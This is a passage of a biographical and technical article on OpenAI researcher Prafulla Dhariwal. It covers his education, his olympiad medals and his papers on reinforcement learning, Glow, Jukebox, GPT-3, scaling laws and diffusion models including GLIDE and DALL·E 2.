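# Prafulla Dhariwal: from MIT to leading GPT-4o at OpenAI

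## Who is Prafulla Dhariwal, and how did he come to OpenAI?

Prafulla Dhariwal is an artificial intelligence researcher from Pune, India. He joined OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, as an intern in 2016, while he was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He is best known for leading the team behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 as its first model to handle text, images and sound in a single system. By then he had co-written many of OpenAI's papers on programs that produce images, music and text. He was little known outside the field until OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly credited him with GPT-4o. Indian news outlets profiled him within days.

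Those profiles supply most of what is in print about his early life, but they are less independent of one another than they look. American Kahani's *Meet Prafulla Dhariwal, the Indian American Prodigy Behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's Latest Innovation* (2024) takes its facts from The Mint, the Indian Express, Mid-Day and Analytics India Magazine. Odisha TV's *Meet Prafulla Dhariwal* (2024) cites Times Now for part of its account. When several profiles give the same exam mark or grade, it may well come from a single source. The science olympiads have their own records.

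### Pune and the science olympiads

Dhariwal finished school at P Jog Junior College in Pune, according to American Kahani. (In the state of Maharashtra, a junior college teaches the last two years of school.) Singh's (2024) Free Press Journal profile, *Who Is Prafulla Dhariwal?*, reports that he won a National Talent Search Scholarship from the Indian government in 2009. In his final school examinations he scored 295 marks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, out of 300 according to Republic World's *OpenAI's GPT-4o*. This won him the Abasaheb Naravane Memorial Prize, which the state examination board gives each year to outstanding students.

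Profiles of Dhariwal differ on his university entrance test scores. Singh and American Kahani report 330 out of 360 in the JEE-Mains, the national test for engineering colleges, and 190 in Maharashtra's own test. Republic World reverses the two scores, almost certainly by mistake, since the national test was the one marked out of 360 at the time.

All the profiles that list his medals give the same three olympiad golds: astronomy in 2009, mathematics in 2012 and physics in 2013. Each country sends a small team of school students to these yearly international contests. The organisers give gold to everyone who reaches a set mark, so a single contest produces dozens of gold medallists.

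Prafulla Susil Dhariwal won a gold medal at the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad, held in Argentina that July. The Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for India lists him with 28 points, in joint 33rd place, ahead of roughly 94% of contestants. He solved four of the six problems perfectly, for seven points each, and scored nothing on the third and sixth, which are by custom the hardest. All six Indians together scored four points on the third problem and two on the sixth. Debdyuti Banerjee, also with 28 points, won the team's only other gold, and India came 11th. DNA's *India shines at math Olympiad*, a newspaper report from the time, names Dhariwal as one of two students from Pune on the team and gives the same tally of two golds, three silvers and an honourable mention.

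The evidence for Dhariwal's astronomy medal comes from the Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education (HBCSE) in Mumbai, which trains India's olympiad teams, rather than from the contest's organisers. HBCSE's *Past performance in IOAA* lists him as winning gold in the junior group of the International Astronomy Olympiad at Hangzhou, China, in November 2009, along with the prize for best junior. India won five golds and a silver there. He was not on the Indian team for the similarly named International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, held in Tehran a few weeks earlier. Press profiles name the right competition but leave out the best-junior prize.

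The evidence for Dhariwal's physics gold comes from press profiles. The International Physics Olympiad's *Minutes of the Meetings of the International Board* (2013) record that 374 contestants from 82 countries, including India, competed in Copenhagen that July, and that 41 won gold medals with scores of 38.6 points or more. The minutes name the winners of special prizes but not the ordinary medallists, so they neither confirm nor contradict the claim. There is fair reason to believe it, since the same profiles are right about his other two medals.

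### MIT, 2013 to 2017

A student with his marks would normally have gone to one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering colleges. According to Odisha TV, he told the newspaper Mid-Day in 2013 that he was preparing for the IIT entrance exam and also hoped to study at MIT. In remarks quoted by American Kahani, he said the choice was hard, but he chose MIT because it offered him a scholarship that covered tuition and housing.

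On his personal website, Dhariwal writes that he studied "computers, math and physics" at MIT. Singh reports that he earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics in 2017 with a grade average of 5.0 out of 5.0, which at MIT means an A in every graded subject. Republic World and Odisha TV repeat the figure, but none of the three outlets names a source for it, so it is best treated as a press report.

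American Kahani also lists two internships and two undergraduate research positions before OpenAI, without giving dates. He interned as a software engineer at Pinterest, the image-sharing company, and as a quantitative analyst at D.E. Shaw, an investment firm that trades using mathematical models. At MIT he did research in a computer vision group, which works on getting computers to interpret images, and at a centre that studies intelligence in both brains and machines.

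### A student paper on quantum queries

Dhariwal's publication list includes one paper unrelated to AI, *Improved Quantum Query Complexity Bounds for Some Graph Problems*, which he wrote with Vinay Mayar and lists under its own heading, "Quantum complexity."

The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of questions about the input that an algorithm must ask to be sure of the answer. *Quantum Speedup Based on Classical Decision Trees* (2019) defines it using adaptive questions, meaning that each may depend on the answers so far. The measure leaves out the computation between questions, which makes it a crude guide to running time but simple enough to prove things about.

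In this branch of mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them, such as towns and roads. Suppose you want to find out whether a traveller can get from every town to every other, but you can only check whether a road joins two given towns. With 10,000 towns there are almost 50 million pairs, and in the worst case an ordinary algorithm has to check all of them.

A quantum algorithm can do better because it can make many queries at once in a weighted combination called a superposition. A measurement returns only one result, so the algorithm's steps must be designed to make the useful result likely. The standard example is Grover's search algorithm, which finds one marked entry among a million with about a thousand queries. For graphs, Dürr, Heiligman and colleagues (2004) showed in *Quantum query complexity of some graph problems* that the connectivity problem just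 described takes on the order of n√n quantum queries for n towns. For 10,000 towns, that is around a million, ignoring constant factors. If the algorithm can instead look up a given town's neighbours one at a time, the number falls to the order of n, or around 10,000.

Results of this kind include upper bounds, which are algorithms that solve a problem with a certain number of queries, and lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can use fewer. For connectivity, Dürr and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. There was still room for improvement on other problems, such as bipartite matching, where the task is to make as many pairs as possible between two groups, such as applicants and jobs, when only some pairings are allowed. In 2019, *Quantum Speedup Based on Classical Decision Trees* gave a new upper bound for bipartite matching, using Lin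 and Lin's surprising discovery that an ordinary query algorithm can sometimes yield an improved quantum one.

Dhariwal and Mayar's paper belongs to this line of work. According to its title, the two students tightened the known bounds for some graph problems. Dhariwal did not continue in this field, and everything else on his list is about machine learning.

### From intern to research scientist

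According to all the profiles, he started at OpenAI as a research intern in May 2016. If he graduated in 2017, the year they give, he had about a year of his degree left when he started.

OpenAI was then five months old. Altman, Elon Musk, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever and others had founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its stated aim was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole and to publish its findings. It had a few dozen staff and no product to sell, and it would not release ChatGPT for more than six years. Much of its early work was on two kinds of machine learning, and Dhariwal would work on both.

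Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Children learn to ride a bicycle in roughly this way. Nobody can tell them which muscles to tense, so they try different movements and repeat those that keep the bicycle upright. For a computer, the reward is a number, such as the score in a video game, and training adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. In April 2016, a month before Dhariwal arrived, OpenAI released a free collection of games and simulated tasks on which researchers could test such programs.

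A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images or sound like them. Many phone keyboards use a small one to suggest the next word. It has learned from a large amount of typed text which words tend to follow which, and anyone who keeps accepting its suggestions ends up with a new sentence. The model improves by giving a higher probability to the word that came next in the training text, rather than by trial and error with rewards. Researchers also call this unsupervised learning because nobody has to label the examples by hand.

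Dhariwal sorts the work on his website under headings like these. He lists 11 of the 19 items under generative models, three under reinforcement learning and two under unsupervised learning. The two under unsupervised learning, one of which is the paper on the language model GPT-3, also describe generative models in the sense just given.

None of the profiles gives a date for his move from intern to research scientist, the title he uses on the site. The earliest dated item on his publication list is a generative-modelling paper for a conference held in April 2017, a few weeks before MIT's graduation ceremony that June. Its eight authors include Sutskever and another OpenAI founder, John Schulman. The list doesn't show whether Dhariwal was an intern or already an employee at the time.

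### How to read credit on AI papers

Almost all of Dhariwal's publications have several authors, and one paper has 31. Readers have to rely on three loose conventions to work out what he did himself.

The first is the order of names. Machine-learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first, and often list the senior researchers who supervised it last. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists mostly list names alphabetically, and AI researchers sometimes do too. Dhariwal is the first of ten authors on OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reinforcement-learning code, only because the names are in alphabetical order.

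Authors marked as equal contributors, normally with an asterisk and a note, share first credit regardless of the order of their names. Dhariwal is listed second of two authors on the paper for Glow, an image-generating model from 2018, though both have the asterisk. Four of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors have the mark, but Dhariwal, who is listed sixth, does not. Singh notes that Dhariwal calls himself a co-creator of both GPT-3 and Glow in his X profile. The term is fair for both, but he shared credit for Glow equally with one other author, while his share of the much larger GPT-3 paper is unspecified. Counting the student paper with Mayar, he has an asterisk on eight of the 19 items on his site.

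The most informative convention is the contribution statement, usually near the end of a paper, which lists who had the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and supervised. Not every paper includes one, and the authors agree the wording among themselves without any outside check. For some of its largest systems, OpenAI has published credits that group names under roles such as "lead" or "core contributor". These credits are good evidence of who was responsible for which part of a project, but much weaker evidence of whose ideas it used, since a lead may have designed the system or mainly organised the people who did.

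## What did he work on at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020?

At OpenAI, Dhariwal published on generative models both before and after his two papers on reinforcement learning. His first OpenAI paper, on generative models, came out in November 2016, about six months after he arrived, according to dblp's *Prafulla Dhariwal*, a page in an online bibliography of computer science. The two reinforcement-learning papers followed in June and July 2017, and one of them is among the best known in that field. From July 2018 on, every new paper was about generative models.

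Dhariwal worked on generative models first, spent some time on reinforcement learning, and then returned to generative models. We can't tell from the papers' publication dates how he divided his time in 2016, because papers come out months after the work is done. He gives no reason for the change on his website.

### A first paper on generative models

The 2016 paper combined two kinds of generative model, the variational autoencoder and the autoregressive model. In an autoencoder, one neural network compresses an image into a short code, and a second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder, which Diederik (Durk) Kingma had introduced with Max Welling in 2013, the codes follow a known probability distribution, so decoding a random code gives a new image. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from those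 before it. It can be very accurate, but it has no code that sums up the whole image.

Several groups had tried an autoregressive model as the decoder and found that the combined model did not use the code. Researchers usually blamed the training process. Chen, Kingma and colleagues argued in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) that the problem would remain even with perfect training. Sending information through the code adds a small penalty, because the first network only approximates the ideal codes for each image. When the decoder can predict each pixel from all the earlier ones, the model avoids this penalty by leaving the code empty.

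To fix this, they deliberately weakened the decoder. A decoder with access to only a small window of nearby pixels can still reproduce texture, but it has to get the overall shape from the code. The model set records on three standard sets of simple images, including handwritten digits, and was competitive on small colour photographs. Dhariwal was the fifth author, and his co-authors included Kingma, Schulman and Sutskever.

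### Proximal Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the part of a system that chooses actions, by giving each available action a probability. A common way to train it is to let it act for a while, estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and make those more likely. The updated policy differs from the one that produced the data, so the system has to collect new data before the next update. Training repeatedly on the same data would require less data collection, but it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses.

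Schulman had already worked on this problem. His earlier method, trust region policy optimization, set a limit on how far the policy could move in one update, but it was complicated and did not work with some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, usually known as PPO. For each action in the data, it computes this score, and training tries to raise the average:

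min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of +1, and training has already made it 1.5 times as likely as before. Without clipping, its score would be 1.5 and would keep rising as the action became more likely. Clipping cuts the ratio to 1.2. The score is the smaller of the two values, so making the action even more likely would not raise it above 1.2.

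Now suppose a bad action, with an advantage of −1, has also become 1.5 times as likely. The two values are −1.5 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.5. The full penalty remains, so training still pushes the probability back down. The limit therefore applies only to changes that would improve the score.

The team first compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, running each version three times per task. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant random behaviour and 1 the best result. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a penalty for large changes instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because the system did much worse than random on one task. PPO also beat several older methods on almost all these tasks. The team also used it to train a simulated humanoid to run towards a moving target and to get up off the ground while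 being pelted with cubes.

PPO's results on 49 Atari video games were more mixed. By average score over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO did best on 30 games and a rival method, ACER, on 18. By the score over the last 100 rounds, ACER did best on 28 and PPO on 19. ACER often played better by the end of training, so the case for PPO rested on its speed of learning and simplicity. According to Schulman and colleagues, it takes only a few lines of changes to an ordinary program of this type.

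Developers now use PPO and methods derived from it to fine-tune language models and train robots. Theorists are still studying when its training settles on a solution, as in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026). Dhariwal was the third of five authors on the original PPO paper. The fourth was Alec Radford, who later led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language models. The original paper has no contribution statement, so Dhariwal's share of the work is unclear.

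His other reinforcement-learning paper, published a month earlier, was about exploration, which is how a system tries unfamiliar actions to find better ones, usually by adding some randomness to each action. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) instead added randomness to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at the start of each attempt, so that the system behaved in an unusual but consistent way throughout. In one simulated running task, this got the system past a dead end in which others flipped onto their backs and wriggled forward. It was not enough for very hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

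The team released code for the method in OpenAI Baselines, a set of reference implementations that other researchers could build on and compare their own work with. Dhariwal's co-authors on Baselines included Radford and Schulman.

### GamePad and Glow

Dhariwal's first paper of 2018, *GamePad*, applied machine learning to mathematical proofs written in Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. Huang, Dhariwal and colleagues (2018) built a tool that turns these proofs into training data, and used it to train simple models to predict the next step and roughly how many steps remained. Dhariwal and Daniel Huang of the University of California, Berkeley, were joint first authors, and Sutskever was a co-author.

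A month later, Dhariwal and Kingma published *Glow*, which introduced an image model, as equal co-authors. The paper began with a general case for generative models (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018). They hoped such models would help AI systems learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. They also suggested that an agent with a realistic model of its world could plan before acting in it. This would be a natural reason for someone in reinforcement learning to take up generative models, but they do not present it as Dhariwal's own.

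Glow is a normalising flow: a generative model built from reversible steps, so that researchers can compute the probability of any example exactly. In one direction, the steps turn an image x into a set of numbers z that resembles simple random noise. In the other, they turn fresh noise into a new image. The change-of-variables formula connects the two probabilities:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

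The last term measures how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around x. For example, suppose z = 2x and z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. Then x lies between 0 and 0.5. The same total probability covers half the length, so the density of x is 2. The formula gives the same answer, because dz/dx is 2 and 1 × 2 = 2.

An image has thousands of dimensions, so the stretching factor becomes the determinant of a huge matrix, which is normally very slow to calculate. Flows use steps whose determinants are easy to calculate. The main step in Glow comes from earlier flows by Laurent Dinh and colleagues, including RealNVP. This step splits the numbers into two halves, leaves one half alone, and uses it to calculate how to scale and shift the other. Since the first half is still there afterwards, the step is easy to undo.

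The flow also has to mix the halves between these steps so that every number gets changed. The network holds a stack of numbers, called channels, for each point in the image. RealNVP reversed their order. Glow multiplies them by a matrix learned during training, using the same matrix at every point, and the inverse matrix undoes the step. This is the "invertible 1×1 convolution" of the paper's full title, where 1×1 means that it mixes the channels at a single point without involving neighbouring points. Kingma and Dhariwal tested it against reversing the order and against a fixed random shuffle, keeping everything else the same. The learned version gave better results and added only about 7% to the running time.

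The main measure was bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to store each colour value when compressing an image with the model's probabilities. Lower is better, and an uncompressed value takes 8 bits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Glow scored 3.35 and RealNVP 3.49. Glow also did better on the other five datasets tested, with a larger gain on photographs of bedrooms than on CIFAR-10 (2.38 against 2.72).

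Glow could also generate realistic faces, 256 pixels square, in under a second. To make a real face smile, Dhariwal and his co-author took the average encoding, z, of smiling faces, subtracted the average for the rest, and moved the face's z in that direction. To improve image quality, they trained the face model on images with fewer colour levels and drew samples from a narrower range of noise, which gives cleaner pictures but less variety.

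### Jukebox

dblp has no new paper by Dhariwal between Glow and May 2020, when two came out in the same month. One was Jukebox, a model that generates songs, complete with singing, as raw sound. Dhariwal, Heewoo Jun and Christine Payne shared first credit, and Radford and Sutskever were among the other three authors.

Many earlier music programs produced only notes, which leave out the sound of a voice or a guitar. Raw audio includes those sounds, but a four-minute song at CD quality is a sequence of about 10 million numbers. In *Jukebox*, Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) dealt with this length by compressing the audio first and then training a model to predict the compressed version.

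Jukebox compresses music with a type of autoencoder called a VQ-VAE. One network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and the system replaces that list with the closest match from a learned "codebook" of 2,048 entries. A song becomes a sequence of these entries, much as a text is a sequence of words, and a decoder can turn the sequence back into sound. Jukebox does this at three levels of detail, with one code for every 8, 32 or 128 numbers in the original audio. At the most compressed level, a second of music takes about 345 codes instead of 44,100 numbers.

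A problem similar to the one from 2016 came up here. When the team trained the three levels together, nearly all the information went through the least compressed level and very little through the top one. They solved this by training three separate autoencoders. They also had to add a measure of how well the reconstruction matched the original at each frequency, because the sound was muddy without it.

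The prediction step uses transformers, the kind of neural network behind the GPT models. The largest, with 5 billion parameters, generates the most compressed codes one at a time, guided by the artist, genre, lyrics and position in the song. Two smaller models, each with a billion parameters, then fill in the finer codes, and the decoder converts the finest ones into sound.

The team collected 1.2 million songs from the web, about half of them in English, and trained the final version on the English ones. Training the largest model took 512 graphics processors four weeks, and adding lyrics took another two. Generating one minute of music took about an hour at the top level and about eight more hours to fill in the detail.

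Dhariwal and colleagues judged the results by ear because they thought standard scores would mean little for music. They found that the harmonies were coherent and the singing often suited the words. But the largest model could process only about 24 seconds of music at a time, and they never heard a chorus repeat. Melodies were usually less interesting than human-written ones, and some recordings had a scratchy noise.

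### GPT-3 and Image GPT

The other paper from May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as nearly all its predecessors. The paper showed that GPT-3 could attempt a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its input, with no further training. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several.

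According to the GPT-3 paper's contribution statement, Dhariwal worked on engineering. He wrote an early version of the code and "developed the memory optimizations for fully half-precision training". He and six others also built the large models and the systems for training them. Sutskever advised him and four colleagues. The statement credits Dario Amodei with designing and leading the research, and Radford with first showing that language models can learn from a few examples.

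Half precision means storing each number in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. For GPT-3, this reduces the space for the parameters alone from 700 gigabytes to 350. But 16 bits cover a much narrower range, so very small numbers can turn into zero and spoil the training. An appendix to Jukebox describes a solution, which is probably closely related to the one for GPT-3. During training, the program keeps running averages for each parameter to decide how far to adjust it. It rescales each block of these averages so that the largest value just fits into the 16-bit format, and stores the scale alongside the block. Dhariwal and colleagues report that they could then train entirely in half precision with no loss of quality.

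The same year, Dhariwal was sixth of eight authors on *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, again with Radford, Jun and Sutskever. The paper described Image GPT, which applied the GPT approach to images by predicting them one pixel at a time.

### Scaling laws

By then OpenAI researchers had found that language models improve very predictably as they grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, set out to learn whether such laws also hold outside language. They trained transformers of many sizes on images, video, pictures paired with captions, and mathematics problems, and compared them with earlier results for text. One formula fitted all of them:

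L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of data, and x is the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The constant L∞ is the loss that would remain however large x became. The paper treats it as an estimate of the randomness in the data, which no model could predict. The second term is the part of the loss that a bigger model can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, α was 0.24 for model size, so doubling the model removed about 15% of that part. For text, α was only 0.07, and doubling the model reduced the loss by about 5%.

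Henighan and colleagues were more surprised that the best way to use computing power hardly depended on the type of data. With ten times as much computing power, the ideal model was about five times larger, whether it was learning from video or mathematics. They concluded that most of any extra power should go into bigger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, however, researchers at DeepMind found that for language models, model size and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. Henighan and colleagues had already noticed that their trends for data and computing power would eventually contradict each other, so at least one had to stop holding.

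The general form of the law has held up better. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) fitted power laws to a newer kind of image model that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of pixel by pixel.

Dhariwal wrote the 2020 paper with 18 others, including Radford and Schulman. Sutskever appears only in the acknowledgements. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and the contribution statement lists two pieces of engineering by Dhariwal. He, Jun, Radford and Jacob Jackson used techniques from Jukebox to develop the code and training methods for the VQ-VAEs that compressed the video and some of the images. He was also one of six people who built and maintained the code for training large transformers.

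## What did he contribute to diffusion models from 2021 to 2023?

Between 2021 and 2023, Dhariwal published mainly on diffusion models, the type of model behind OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. Working with a small group of colleagues, especially Alex Nichol, he helped make these existing models faster, improve their image quality and find better ways to steer them with labels and text. He shares first authorship of four of the main papers from these years.

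### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model is a generative model that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon developed a closely related method in 2019. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel connected the two methods and produced high-quality images. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) credit all three groups in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, their first paper on the subject.

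Training begins with a real image, x₀. The program mixes it with random noise, ε, in proportions that depend on a step number, t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.25, for example, the program multiplies the image by 0.5 and the noise by about 0.87. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise, which is known because the program added it.

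To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it, usually adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats. Removing all the predicted noise at once would produce a blur, because pure noise is consistent with almost any picture and the network's best single prediction is an average of them all. With each step, the picture becomes more definite and the next prediction gets easier.

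### Fewer steps, with Alex Nichol

Nichol and Dhariwal have equal credit on their first paper, from February 2021, which made two main changes to Ho's version. One was to the variance, which sets how much fresh noise the program adds at each step. Ho and colleagues had fixed it in advance, but Nichol and Dhariwal trained the network to pick a value between the upper and lower limits given by theory.

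They did this to raise the probability that the model gives to real images, the measure Dhariwal had used for Glow. On 64-by-64-pixel versions of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their best model needed only 3.53 bits per dimension, compared with 3.81 for Glow. To their surprise, the change also made generating images much faster. They had trained with 4,000 steps, and generating one image with all of them took several minutes. With learned variances, 100 steps gave nearly the same quality in seconds. Below 50 steps, DDIM, a method another group had developed in parallel, still gave better pictures.

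The other change was to the noise schedule, the rate at which ᾱ_t falls. Ho's schedule destroyed small images so early that Nichol and Dhariwal could skip up to a fifth of the denoising steps with little harm. They replaced it with a schedule based on a squared cosine, which adds noise more slowly. They called the choice of function arbitrary and expected similar curves to work as well. According to *Conditional Variational Diffusion Models* (2023), cosine-shaped schedules had become standard in many applications.

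### Beating GANs

The best image generators at the time were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. GANs make sharp pictures in a single step, but they are hard to train and often miss part of the variety in the data. BigGAN-deep was the leading model on ImageNet.

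Researchers usually compare such models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a score of how closely generated images match real ones as a set. Lower is better. A program passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the network's internal measurements, or features. If there were only one feature, the score would be:

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the feature's averages in the two sets, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. The full version covers many features at once and accounts for how they vary together. A model that generated the same perfect dog every time would score badly, because its images would not vary.

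In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol, again credited equally, began by improving the network. They used ablations, which change one part of a system at a time to measure its effect. Their starting model had an FID of 15.33 on 128×128-pixel images. Attention relates distant parts of an image, and using it at three scales instead of one lowered the score by 0.72. Running four attention units in parallel at each scale lowered it by 0.54. The largest single gain, 1.20, came from a BigGAN component that shrinks and enlarges images inside the network. Together the three changes lowered FID by 3.14, more than the sum of their separate effects. A deeper network also helped but took too long to train.

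Their second improvement was classifier guidance. Guidance is a way of steering a diffusion model towards a label or description, usually at some cost in variety. Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate classifier to recognise objects in noisy images, then used it to adjust each denoising step:

new μ = μ + s × Σ × ∇ log p(y | x_t)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the model's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner image, and y is the label, such as "corgi". The last factor is the direction of pixel change that would most increase the classifier's confidence in that label, and s controls the strength of the steering. Sohl-Dickstein's group and Song's had already steered diffusion models with classifiers, as the paper acknowledges. Dhariwal and Nichol strengthened the steering and measured the effect on a large, varied dataset.

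Early tests used a model trained without labels. With s at 1, the classifier gave the intended label a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look right. With s at 10, pictures meant to show corgis looked like corgis.

The trade-off is clearest in a model trained with labels at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Without guidance, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.63. Setting s to 1 raised precision to 0.82 and lowered recall to 0.52, and setting it to 10 moved them further, to 0.88 and 0.32. FID depends on both quality and variety, so it was best with s at 1, where it was 4.59, compared with 10.94 without guidance and 9.11 with s at 10.

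| Image size (pixels) | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion, no guidance | Diffusion, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 |

The table shows FID scores on ImageNet. At the two larger sizes, the title's claim holds only with guidance. It also depends on counting variety, because BigGAN-deep had higher precision at all three sizes, and Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' pictures to be of similar quality. The diffusion model scored better because it covered much more of the data, including single flamingos as well as flocks. Without guidance, the improved network still beat the best GANs on smaller ImageNet pictures and on separate collections of bedrooms, horses and cats. GANs were still faster. The diffusion scores in the table took 250 steps per image, although 25 steps with guidance were enough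 to match or beat BigGAN-deep.

Ho and Tim Salimans soon raised a sharper objection. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which they had first presented at a workshop in 2021, they pointed out that classifier guidance resembles an attempt to fool a classifier. FID itself relies on a classifier, so guided images might score well partly for the wrong reason. Their alternative dispenses with the classifier. During training, the program sometimes hides the label, so one network learns to predict the noise both with and without it. When generating, the program exaggerates the difference:

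new ε = ε(no label) + s × (ε(label) − ε(no label))

Classifier-free guidance also produced very realistic images, which suggests that the quality of guided diffusion did not come just from exploiting weaknesses in the classifier. It needs no second network and works with any text, and it soon replaced the classifier method, including in Dhariwal's own work.

### GLIDE

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, December 2021) generated images from written descriptions instead of labels. Nichol, Dhariwal and Aditya Ramesh share first authorship. The main model had 3.5 billion parameters and produced 64×64-pixel images, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 256×256.

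They compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance, which adapts Dhariwal and Nichol's method to use CLIP, an earlier OpenAI system. CLIP has one network for images and another for captions. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar. CLIP guidance steers the image to match the caption more closely.

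People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, although CLIP guidance did better on CLIP's own measure of how well images match their captions. Nichol and colleagues showed people pairs of images and converted their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For realism, classifier-free guidance scored 83 and CLIP guidance −73, which means classifier-free guidance would win about 71% of comparisons. For matching the caption, the ratings were 111 and 29. The team suspected that CLIP guidance was finding images that scored well because of flaws in CLIP. Ho and Salimans had a similar concern about classifiers.

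They also compared GLIDE with the first DALL·E, OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter autoregressive image model from earlier that year. Judges preferred GLIDE 87% of the time for realism and 69% for matching the caption, even though each DALL·E image was the one CLIP rated best among many candidates. Users could also edit photographs with GLIDE by erasing part of a picture and describing what should go there.

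OpenAI did not release this model because the team thought it would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation and deepfakes. Instead, they released a much smaller model with 300 million parameters. They trained it on a dataset from which they had filtered out images of people, along with many images of violence and hate symbols. When they tried to make it produce unwanted images, they never got a recognisable image of a human.

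They reported that the filtering had limits. The small model drew more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and it could still edit photographs. Combined with a public version of CLIP, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. But the same CLIP did about as well with a diffusion model that anyone could already download, so the team concluded that releasing the small model added little to that risk.

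### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 followed in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal et al., 2022) describes its design. Dhariwal shares first credit with Ramesh, Nichol and Casey Chu, and Mark Chen is the fifth author.

The system splits the task in two. A model called the prior reads the caption and generates a CLIP image embedding, a summary of what the picture should contain and its style. A diffusion model called the decoder then turns that embedding into a picture. Two more diffusion models enlarge the result from 64 pixels square to 256 and then to 1,024. In symbols, with x for the image, y for the caption and z for the embedding:

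P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

The first factor is the decoder and the second is the prior. The team built the prior both as an autoregressive model and as a diffusion model. The diffusion version gave better results with less computing power.

DALL·E 2's gain over GLIDE was in variety. Judges found its images more varied 71% of the time, but chose them 49% of the time for realism and 45% for matching the caption. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the added variety to splitting the system into two stages. Strong guidance makes GLIDE's pictures converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. In DALL·E 2, the embedding fixes the content before guidance begins, so guiding the decoder improves the lighting and shadows without reducing the variety between embeddings.

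The embedding also lost information. The system mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE did when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. It struggled to spell words on signs, perhaps because CLIP embeddings do not record spelling precisely.

Dhariwal also co-wrote the 2022 paper on Point-E, a system that generates a picture of an object from a description and then turns that picture into a three-dimensional cloud of coloured points. In 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 3, which improved on DALL·E 2 largely by training on more detailed, computer-generated captions.

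### Consistency models

All these systems were slow. GLIDE took 15 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, because its network had to run once for every step. In his last papers of the period, Dhariwal worked on cutting the process to a single step. Yang Song, who had helped found the field and was now at OpenAI, led the work.

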